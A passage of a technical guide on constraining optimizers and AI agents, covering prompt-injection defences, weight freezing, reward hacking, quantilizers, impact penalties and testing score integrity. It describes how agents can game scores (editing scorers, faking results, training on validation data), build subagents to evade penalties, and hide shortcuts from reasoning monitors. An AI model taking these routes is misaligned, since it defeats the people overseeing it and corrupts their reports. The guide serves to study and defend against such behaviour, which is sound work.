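GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so the attack figures are less informative about the best models. The experiments also used no policies on tool calls, so they don't show how well those policies work or what drawbacks they have. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on a value, so the software may not always provide the guarantee intended in the design.

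### Checking plans and narrowing grants

CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it may discover a forbidden step only after doing most of the work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan into a diagram with finitely many states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram. One of its rules says that on every path, a payment may not use a recipient or an amount from an untrusted source:

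always (send money → not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted))

If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, which monitors can't enforce. For example, it can check a rule that somebody must resolve or escalate a security incident before the plan ends. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT treats each loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

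Two other designs try to avoid granting agents too much permission. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes permissions that last for one task. The user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the computing environment each set different parts of a permission, and none can set another's part. A document that the agent reads therefore can't determine where the agent sends its results. These permissions can only narrow what the user has authorized.

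*AgentCap* (2026) issues signed permissions that specify an action, a resource, a purpose, a time limit and a budget. An agent can pass a permission to another agent it starts, but the new agent can't exceed the first agent's permissions. Before the system runs, a separate tool looks for combinations of rules that permit too much or too little. On two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentCap made attacks succeed less often against every model, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4.

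## Test what freezing part of a neural network prevents

People who fine-tune a neural network (train it further for a new purpose) often freeze most of its weights, either to save computing power or because those weights seem to produce a behaviour they want to keep. The frozen weights don't change, but the network's output depends on all its weights, so training the others may still change the behaviour.

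### What usually stays trainable

A network is a series of layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of shifts b, and applies a fixed function σ to each result:

output = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A layer's width is the length of its output, and the network's depth is the number of layers.

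Even if W is frozen, designers often leave one of two smaller sets of parameters trainable. One set belongs to the normalization layers that many networks contain. These layers bring each number to a standard range, multiply it by its own scale γ and add its own shift β. Training only γ and β can stretch, shrink or move each number, but can't change how W mixes the inputs.

The other is a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA. It adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to the frozen matrix W, so W becomes W + BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the added matrix has rank at most r, so it can respond to at most r independent patterns in the input. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000, and there are only 2,000 scales and shifts.

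### Image classifiers with random frozen weights

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze the weights of image classifiers at random values. They trained only the scales and shifts that batch normalization applies after standardizing numbers across a batch of examples. In a classifier with 110 layers, these made up 8,300 of the 1.7 million parameters. It reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, compared with 10% for random guessing and 93.3% when all the parameters were trained. A network with 866 layers, trained the same way, reached 82%.

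ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses. The controls are the most useful part of this experiment:

| What they trained in the 200-layer network | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scales and shifts | 32% |
| Scales, shifts and the output layer | 57% |
| Output layer only | 2.7% |
| As many ordinary weights as there are scales and shifts, chosen at random | No more than 4% |

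The output layer has more than ten times as many parameters as the scales and shifts, yet training it alone achieved almost nothing. How tightly a freeze constrains a network therefore depends more on where the trainable parameters are than on how many there are.

Training also set between a quarter and a third of the scales so close to zero that Frankle and colleagues could replace them with exactly zero without losing accuracy. The weights behind those features were still there, but the rest of the network no longer received anything from them. If a designer freezes the weights that compute a feature but leaves its scale trainable, training can switch the feature off, just as a self-modifying program can stop calling a locked safety check.

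### Why scales and shifts can be enough

In *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) proved that with enough random frozen weights, some setting of the scales and shifts reproduces a smaller target network exactly. The frozen network uses two layers for each target layer of width d, and the first of the two has width d².

To see why this works, ignore σ for a moment. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two frozen matrices, and Γ the scales between them. Together they act as a single matrix:

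W₂ΓW₁ = γ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + γ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + γₙuₙvₙᵀ, where n = d²

Here uⱼ is column j of W₂ and vⱼᵀ is row j of W₁. Each product uⱼvⱼᵀ is a fixed d × d matrix, and γⱼ sets how much of it to add. The target matrix has d² entries, so matching it means solving d² equations with d² unknown scales. If the frozen weights are random, these equations have a solution with probability 1.

ReLU would normally prevent this, but large enough shifts keep every intermediate value positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The second layer's shifts then cancel the effect of the earlier ones. This works only if the inputs are bounded, which the theorem assumes.

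For d = 16, each target layer has 256 weights, while the frozen pair has 8,192 random weights plus 272 trainable scales and 272 trainable shifts. Giannou and colleagues also prove a version for deeper, narrower networks with skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer and add them back later. Neither version covers a frozen network the same size as its target. Such a network has only d scales per layer to match d² weights, so it probably can't match most targets exactly.

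Burkholz (2024), in *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs*, extended the result to the convolutional networks common in image recognition and to many activation functions besides ReLU. Excluding some unusual targets also reduces the required width slightly, from 256 to 241 in the example above.

These theorems establish which settings exist, but training may not find them. Burkholz fully trained a target network that scored 94.94% on CIFAR-10, then calculated scales and shifts that made a random frozen network imitate it and score 94.93%. When Burkholz instead trained the scales and shifts of a comparable frozen network in the ordinary way, accuracy stopped at 90.35%, even with extra width. So one training run can understate what the trainable parameters could do, and even a 90% success rate would be worrying if the behaviour were harmful.

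### How much rank an adapter needs

For adapters, Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, give a rank that is always enough. Their main theorem concerns a frozen network with L layers and a target with L̄ layers, where L is at least L̄. It divides the frozen layers into L̄ groups of M = L / L̄ layers (rounded down, with any spare layers in the last group), one for each target layer. An exact match exists if every adapter may have rank R, where

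R ≥ (largest rank of W̄ᵢ − Pᵢ) / M, rounded up

W̄ᵢ is the weight matrix of target layer i, and Pᵢ is the product of the frozen matrices in group i. As before, large shifts stop ReLU from having any effect inside a group, so the group's M layers act as one matrix. Each adapter can make a change of rank up to R to that matrix, and M adapters together can make a change of rank up to RM.

The theorem has several conditions:

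- Both networks are fully connected ReLU networks of the same width, D.
- The inputs are bounded.
- The shifts are trainable, as well as the adapters.
- Certain matrices built from the weights are invertible. Random weights satisfy this with probability 1.

Suppose D = 16, the target has two layers and the frozen network has four. Then M = 2. If the frozen weights are random, the difference W̄ᵢ − Pᵢ can have rank up to 16, so adapters of rank 16 / 2 = 8 are enough. Deeper frozen networks need less:

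| Frozen layers | M | Sufficient rank | Frozen weights | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

The adapters need the same number of weights in every row, twice the target's 512. Freezing a larger network therefore doesn't make the target harder to reach, and lowers the rank required in each layer. The required rank also falls if the frozen network already resembles the target. If the differences between the two had rank 4, adapters of rank 2 would be enough in the four-layer network.

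Zeng and Lee tested the four-layer case and found almost no error at rank 8. At lower ranks, ordinary training did better than the adapters constructed for the proof. The bound therefore gives a rank that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a designer can't assume that limiting the adapters to rank 7 is safe.

They also prove that if the first layer of a network is random and frozen, then with probability 1 no setting of the later layers exactly reproduces even a one-layer target. One reason is that ReLU gives 0 for many different inputs, so the frozen layer can give the same output for two inputs. Every later layer must then also give the same output for both, which is the kind of invariant used to prove that an optimizer cannot reach a banned behaviour. With four layers of width 16, retraining the last three changes 768 weights and fails, whereas rank-4 adapters on all four layers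 have 512 weights and succeed. But the proof rules out only an exact match, and only for a random first layer. A trained first layer may pass on everything the later ones need.

Zeng and Lee show that adapters whose rank is half the model's internal width can turn one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into another of the same size. Their proof leaves out skip connections, which real transformers have. It also requires a much higher rank than people normally use, so it is weak evidence about whether a typical small adapter could undo a given behaviour.

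### Small updates to trained language models

Research from 2026 has begun to examine lower ranks. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) notes that Zeng and Lee didn't analyse any training method, and derives the accuracy that gradient-based training reaches at each rank. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, studies a single attention head, a component of a transformer that determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. For a known target, the paper gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest possible error at each rank. The lower bound holds for every adapter of that rank, so it can prove that an adapter is too small to imitate the target closely.

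What a freeze prevents depends on the task. If part of the target update responds only to inputs that never occur, an adapter can leave that part out without affecting the result, however large it is. Testing a freeze on one kind of input could therefore give the wrong answer for another. In one example from the paper, the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 20,000, leaving a wide gap between what is provably enough and what is provably too little. Conangla Planes also stresses that the bounds cover the head's attention and not the model's final output, since later layers can amplify or cancel an error.

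Very small updates can have large effects on a model that has already been through training. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained just 13 numbers in a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters, and it reached 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme form of adapter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula:

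change in W = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of the frozen matrix, the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ.

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store a method for solving mathematics problems. The frozen weights presumably contained most of the ability, and the update made the model use it. A designer who freezes a model to keep it from gaining an ability should first check whether the model already has it.

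Morris and colleagues got this result with reinforcement learning, and found that training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. If they had tried only worked examples, they would have missed how much training 13 parameters can improve performance.

Results can also depend on what the frozen weights contain. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares a frozen slice of Google's Gemma 4 31B with a frozen random transformer of the same width. On one task, the training loss with the random transformer stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps, while the slice of Gemma did better. Frankle and colleagues got good results from random weights in image classifiers, but we can't assume that random frozen weights will work for every task.

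### When other parts make up for a missing one

A designer has to find the weights behind a behaviour before freezing them. A common method is ablation, in which researchers remove a component, or replace its output with one from an unrelated input, and measure how much the behaviour degrades. But later components often compensate for the change, an effect called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured the score the model gave to its preferred next word. Later layers compensated most for ablated middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more, and some layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less.

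That 70% isn't a general rule. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several models, using ordinary text. The amount of repair varied widely between heads and between words, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They attributed part of the repair to the final normalization layer. Removing a head tends to shrink the numbers that reach this layer, which then scales up everything that remains. On average, this made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers.

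More recent work disagrees about what is happening. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backups that stay dormant until the main components fail. Its main example is the language model GPT-2-small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce "Mary", but removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main ones are working. To find backups, they look for heads that matter more after the main three are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

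Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a score can seem to recover after a component is removed even if no dormant component becomes active. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 7, for a total of 3. If we remove the first, the second stops subtracting, so the total falls by 3 instead of 10. This looks as if another component had taken over and restored 70% of the loss.

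Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening a signal in steps, instead of deleting it, in four language models that were judging statements true or false. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then start abruptly. A standing counterweight should change in proportion to the signal, as 68 of the 81 components they tested did, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. In the GPT-2-small example, seven of the ten heads they could test were also counterweights. This is good evidence against treating self-repair as an emergency response, though they studied mainly one task and three of those ten heads didn't fit.

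On either account, ablation can make an important component look minor, and a search of the intact model can miss other components that support the same behaviour. Finding a behaviour in some weights doesn't show that it can exist only there. Self-repair also happens without any training, so it isn't evidence of how easily training could rebuild a behaviour elsewhere, or cancel one that the frozen weights still compute. Freezing the weights thought to carry a language model's safety training has sometimes helped preserve it, but hasn't reliably stopped further training of the other weights from weakening it.

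## Decide what to do about the routes that remain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expects that banning a known route and running the search again will produce something very similar. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, he argues that if X scores best and the designer penalizes X, the new best option may well be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

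His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and after they penalize every listed drug, it starts to research a new one. Later patches lead it to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, to pay humans to do it, and to plan an advertising campaign. After the last patch it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved until it can alter brains directly. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked, because the AI may not yet be capable of the next workaround.

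Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

1. The system searches for whatever meets some criterion, so when one option is blocked, the same criterion can favour a similar one.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant neighbour of the blocked option.
3. The designer can't specify exactly what counts as a good result in that domain.

A ban can work for some of the systems described earlier because they fail one of these conditions. Circuits of AND and OR gates fail the second, since they compute only four functions of two inputs and a designer can check all four. The optimizer that must prove each rewritten function equal to the original fails the third, at least for outputs. Autoresearch meets all three, because its agent searches for a low score, can write any Python, and works toward a number that only approximates what the researcher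 wants.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that he largely agreed but drew a different lesson. A system that maximizes X with an improvised penalty for some bad solutions looked "totally doomed" to him, so he doubted that anyone would build one. He argued that if a goal can't be defined explicitly, the system shouldn't be maximizing an explicit definition. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will pick the maximum of anything over a rich space of possibilities. Christiano hoped to build agents that act on human approval instead, and Yudkowsky bet that these would also maximize once somebody worked out the details.

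Christiano may be right about which designs deserve effort, but people still build the kind he dismissed. MEGA, for instance, maximizes accuracy and bans lookup tables. Anyone who has inherited such a system has to decide what to do about the remaining routes around its constraints.

### Bans and approved lists

Suppose an optimizer can reach five designs and always picks the permitted one with the highest score:

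| Design | Score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Yes |
| B | 99 | Yes, in the same way as A |
| C | 98 | Yes, in the same way as A |
| D | 85 | No, but nobody has reviewed it |
| E | 70 | No, and the designer has approved it |

The designer sees A, bans it, and gets B. Banning B produces C, and only the third ban leads to D. The first two bans lower the score by one point each and achieve nothing, while the third lowers it by 13. When a ban barely lowers the score, the search has probably found an equivalent of what was banned, so the designer should look closely at the new winner before assuming the ban worked.

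In general, the designer needs one ban for every harmful design that scores above 85, and by the padding lemma there may be infinitely many. A ban on a whole category would cover A, B and C at once, but the designer would have to write code that detects the category, which is difficult because of Rice's theorem.

An approved list that contains only E needs no bans. It also keeps working if a better optimizer finds a fourth harmful design that scores 97. It gives up 15 points, because D is off limits until somebody reviews it. If the optimizer suggests designs for review in order of score, the reviewer will reject A, B and C before reaching D, so the list may not save much reading. Unlike a ban, though, the list stops designs from going into use before anybody has read them.

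Whether that is worth 15 points depends on how much damage a harmful design does before somebody notices. Say each design runs for a night first, and a harmful one earns nothing that night and does damage worth 200 points. Over N nights:

bans: 85 × (N − 3) − 3 × 200

approved list: 70 × N

The two are equal at 57 nights, and after that the bans do better. With 30 harmful equivalents instead of three, breaking even would take 570 nights. The designer rarely knows how many there are, and if the damage is irreversible, no number of good nights makes up for it. I would be reluctant to rely on bans in that case.

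Yudkowsky also prefers approval, and recommends that AI systems work within conservative categories of approved strategies. But a search will tend to pick the highest-scoring member of an approved category, so the category is only as safe as that member. Approving parts instead of whole designs is riskier still. A designer who approves AND, OR and NOT gates has also approved XOR, which can be built from them, perhaps without realizing it.

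### When more of the proxy can mean less of the real thing

A designer could also try to find a score that is safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a score exists. They compare a true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the optimizer gets. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π earns on average under the two functions. The pair is hackable if the optimizer has two policies π and π′ available such that

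J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve one reward and worsen the other. If no two policies differ in this way, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a value, and the robot's reward is the sum for the rooms it cleans:

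| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy omits only one room, worth no more than either of the others. |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone (true value 1) to the bedroom and kitchen (2). |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one. |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen alone (3). |

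So some simplifications are harmless, but small changes in the numbers can make them unsafe.

The harmless cases are also harmless only if the robot cannot choose at random. Under the proxy in the top row, a robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else earns 0.5 on average, and it earns the same under the true function. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true function. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, so allowing random choices makes this unhackable pair hackable.

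Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the optimizer can use any randomized policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same reward or both rank all policies identically.

The proof rests on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes that action in that state, with less weight on later visits. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these weighted visit counts. Each reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The optimizer can take that step if the set of policies has room for a small step in every direction.

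Considering only policies that are close to the best therefore doesn't help. That set still has room for small steps in every direction, and so does the set of policies with only a little randomness. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem covers both.

A finite set of policies is different because the step that would reveal the disagreement may lead to a policy outside the set. In this case, for any true reward function, there is an unhackable proxy that is nontrivial and doesn't rank the policies identically. The proof gradually changes the true function into one that reverses some ranking. Just before the reversal, the two policies in that ranking must tie, and a function with a tie in place of a strict ranking is unhackable.

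*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that isn't indifferent between them must rank them in either the true order, which makes it equivalent, or the reverse order, which makes it hackable. The correction excludes a few degenerate cases and leaves the main conclusion intact.

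### Why a smaller search space helps

These results give a good reason to restrict what the optimizer can produce. A proxy is hackable only because certain policies conflict, and removing policies never creates a new conflict among the rest. In the second row of the table, the robot has eight policies, and the only conflict is between cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. If the designer forbids cleaning the attic alone, the same proxy becomes unhackable.

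The theorem for finite sets shows that a safe proxy exists, but not that the designer's own proxy is safe. Its proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward function, which the designer usually can't write down. For example, the eight policies were already a finite set before the ban, and the proxy was still hackable.

An unhackable proxy can also be unhelpful. For example, one that gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen never pushes the robot to clean it. Many optimizers also don't have finite search spaces. Training adjusts a neural network's weights in tiny steps, and if the network outputs probabilities of actions, the range of policies it can reach can easily be broad enough for the impossibility theorem to apply. A restricted programming language without randomness fits the finite case better, provided the designer also limits the length of programs.

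Using a simulator adds another difficulty, because an inaccurate one can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when this happens with the reward held fixed. It shows that limiting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a nontrivial safe model, even under the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy. A designer who tests candidates in simulation therefore can't assume that limiting their number will make an inaccurate simulator safe. The paper then relaxes the definition of exploitation and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before exploitation in this relaxed sense becomes possible.

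Hackability, however, is a deliberately strict standard. It counts conflicts even when they involve policies that no search would ever find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and well on human values, which counts as a conflict, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do this. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that designers have usually managed to avoid hacking in practice. They advise limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and validating the result before using it.

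### Optimize less

One precise way to limit the amount of optimization is Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. While a maximizer picks the action with the highest score, a q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

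Its guarantee takes two steps to derive. Discarding everything below the top fraction q and rescaling the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any function that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

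expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

So a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know c and hasn't thought of any harmful actions.

We can apply this to the five designs. Suppose the base distribution produces E 90% of the time, D 9.9% of the time, and A, B and C 0.1% of the time between them, in equal shares. Suppose also that a harmful design does damage worth 1,000 points:

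| Method | Chance of a harmful design | Average score | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 71.5 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 85.1 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 86.4 | 100 |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 100% | 99.0 | 1,000 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100.0 | 1,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer gets nearly all the benefit of D without anyone reviewing D or banning A. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 gains 1.3 points and multiplies the risk by ten. The bound is exact in this example because the harmful designs also score highest, which is the situation a designer should worry about.

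Taylor also proves that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same guarantee. A method that gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. Within that 1/q cap, a method scores highest by giving the top actions as much probability as the cap allows, which makes it a quantilizer.

A related method limits the average loss when some states give false rewards. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) visits every state, then chooses at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 20 good states and one corrupt state pass the threshold, the agent picks the corrupt one about 5% of the time, whereas a maximizer always picks it if its false reward is the highest. The average loss is small when corrupt states are rare. Simpler kinds of randomness, such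 as usually taking the option with the highest observed reward and occasionally a random one, don't have a comparable bound on the loss.

### Where quantilizers fall short

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the base distribution comes from a coding agent that games its tests 5% of the time, a 0.05-quantilizer may game them every time.

Repetition is a more serious problem for optimizers that run in a loop. Suppose a route needs two particular edits, and the base distribution makes each with probability 1 in 100, so it takes the route 1 time in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer may make each edit with probability up to 1 in 10, and so take the route up to 1 time in 100. That is 100 times the base rate, although the limit for a single edit is 10 times. Over a hundred experiments in a night of autoresearch, the bound for harm that depends on the whole sequence grows to 10¹⁰⁰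 times the base rate, which is too large to be useful. If the harm from each step adds up, the bound stays at 10. Quantilizing the whole night's sequence as a single choice would also keep the bound at 10, but would lose most of the benefit of building on earlier results.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee on overall performance also needs a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These cancel out on average in the base distribution, but the top 10% by score might all come from the harmful half, and the quantilizer would then lose the benefits that offset the harm. Carey shows that without such a limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

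Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned and fell over. In the others, an agent had to drive a car out of a valley or play video pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the ordinary agent on all three tasks, but the fairer comparison is with an agent that imitates all the demonstrations. Only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than this imitator, and quantilizers did somewhat worse on the driving and pinball tasks. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which seems to overstate the results. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task.

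How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter. A designer can approximate one without training by drawing many candidates from the base distribution and choosing at random among the best, but it takes about 1/q draws to get one candidate from the top fraction q. For q = 0.01, a single choice would take about a hundred five-minute experiments, or a whole night of autoresearch.

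### Impact penalties and subagents

An impact penalty keeps full optimization but charges the optimizer for side effects:

objective = score − λ × impact

Here λ sets how heavily the designer weighs impact. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the side effects. One version, attainable utility preservation, measures impact as change in the agent's own power. It takes a range of other goals the agent might have had and compares how well the agent could achieve them after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. An agent that seizes a lot of computing power becomes better able to achieve almost every goal, so it receives a large penalty.

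Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can get around such penalties by building a subagent. The penalty applies only to the first agent's power, so it doesn't limit how powerful the subagent can be.

Suppose the first agent could score 10 points on some other goal if it did nothing. Instead, it builds a powerful subagent that shares its main goal. If the subagent obeyed every request, the first agent could now score 50 on the other goal, and its penalty would be the difference, 40. So the subagent helps or obstructs the first agent just enough to keep the score it could reach at 10. The penalty is then |10 − 10| = 0, and the subagent goes on pursuing the main goal. *Appendix*, a companion post, adds that the subagent may not have to do anything. It can be ready to respond to a certain request that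 the first agent never makes. This readiness alone changes what the first agent could achieve, and so controls the penalty.

As with the locked safety check, the designer here constrains one component, and the optimizer gets the same behaviour from another component that the constraint doesn't cover.

Some impact penalties survive the objection, depending largely on their baseline. A *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn. Once the subagent has been built, it exists in both cases, so its activities don't count as a difference, and all the kinds of penalty that Armstrong examined can fail. An *inaction* baseline compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted, and so had never built a subagent. A penalty that uses this baseline and measures changes in the world, instead of one agent's power, still counts what the subagent does.

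For penalties on the agent's own power, Armstrong's results with the inaction baseline depend on what the penalty demands:

| What the penalty demands | Can a subagent get around it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the ability to do X | No |
| Never gain the ability to do X | Yes |
| Keep the ability at a constant level | Yes, to increase it, but not to reduce it |

Designers mostly want penalties to prevent gains in power, but the penalties meant for that purpose are the ones that fail. The inaction baseline also has a drawback. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

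Another reply is to count the subagent's power as the agent's own. That would work if the designer could define a subagent, but this is the same problem as defining a successor of a self-modifying program. A program the agent writes, a person it persuades or a company it hires could each act as a subagent. Limits on what the agent can start or contact may be more dependable, because they stop it from building the subagent, and the designer doesn't have to measure the subagent's power.

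An agent also has to be quite capable to build a subagent that manages its penalty so precisely. I don't think the objection matters much for a coding agent that only needs to be discouraged from deleting files, but it does matter for anyone who hopes the same penalty will later contain a far more capable system.

### Choosing between the remedies

The remaining option is to leave the routes open and check the result somewhere the optimizer can't influence. For autoresearch, that means timing the training and rescoring the saved model outside the agent's reach. Although a person can't approve a hundred scripts a night, they could read the winning script.

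Reading a model's reasoning becomes much less useful as a check if the designer trains the model against that check. In an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), penalizing what a model wrote in its reasoning made terms related to shortcuts 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Reading the reasoning may also become less useful for other reasons. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Checks on results, such as rescoring a saved model, don't depend on what a model writes about itself.

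Most designers will need more than one remedy. For instance, a ban can be a reasonable stopgap while somebody builds the outside check, as long as nobody mistakes it for the solution.

| Remedy | When it fits | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the known routes | The designer can list every equivalent, or the harm is small and reversible. | Little, until the bans reach the last harmful design | The search finds an equivalent that nobody has banned. |
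| Approve designs in advance | The harm is severe, and a few reviewed designs are good enough. | Better designs that nobody has reviewed | A reviewer makes a mistake, or approved parts combine into something harmful. |
| Restrict the language | The task fits a small language, and someone can prove that no permitted program has the forbidden behaviour. | Everything the language can't express | The proof leaves out an effect that matters, such as timing. |
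| Remove the incentive | The designer controls the objective and knows how each route raises the score. | Good strategies that the new objective doesn't reward | Selection among agents brings the incentive back. |
| Optimize less | The designer can't list the harmful designs but has a source of mostly harmless ones. | Unusual designs with very high scores | The source is worse than the designer thinks, or risk builds up over repeated choices. |
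| Check behaviour from outside | Someone can measure the behaviour where the optimizer can't interfere. | Time and extra runs | The check omits something, or its results feed back into the search. |

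## Measure whether the constraint holds under search

After locking a file or moving a check out of the optimizer's reach, a designer still has to test whether the protection works. The test needs attacks that succeed when the protection is off and a score that the optimizer can't influence.

### A test procedure

1. **Name the routes.** For autoresearch, four obvious ones are editing the frozen scoring file, printing a false score, deleting the time limit and training on the validation text.
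2. **Write an attack for each route.** A short script that takes the route on purpose shows whether the route is open and whether the logs would reveal it.
3. **Lock the routes one at a time, then all together.** Include a condition with no locks for comparison.
4. **Run the real optimizer under each condition.** It should have its normal instructions and its full budget, with no hint about the routes.
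5. **Recompute the score out of reach.** Save whatever the optimizer produced, score it on another machine with a clean copy of the evaluator, and compare the result with the reported score.
6. **Record what the second score can't show.** The two scores will agree if the model trained on the validation text, so log which files the training script reads. Time the training with an outside clock.

Four locks can be combined in 16 ways, but testing six conditions (no lock, each lock alone, and all four) is usually enough to show which lock is responsible for the effect and whether the optimizer switches to another route when one is closed.

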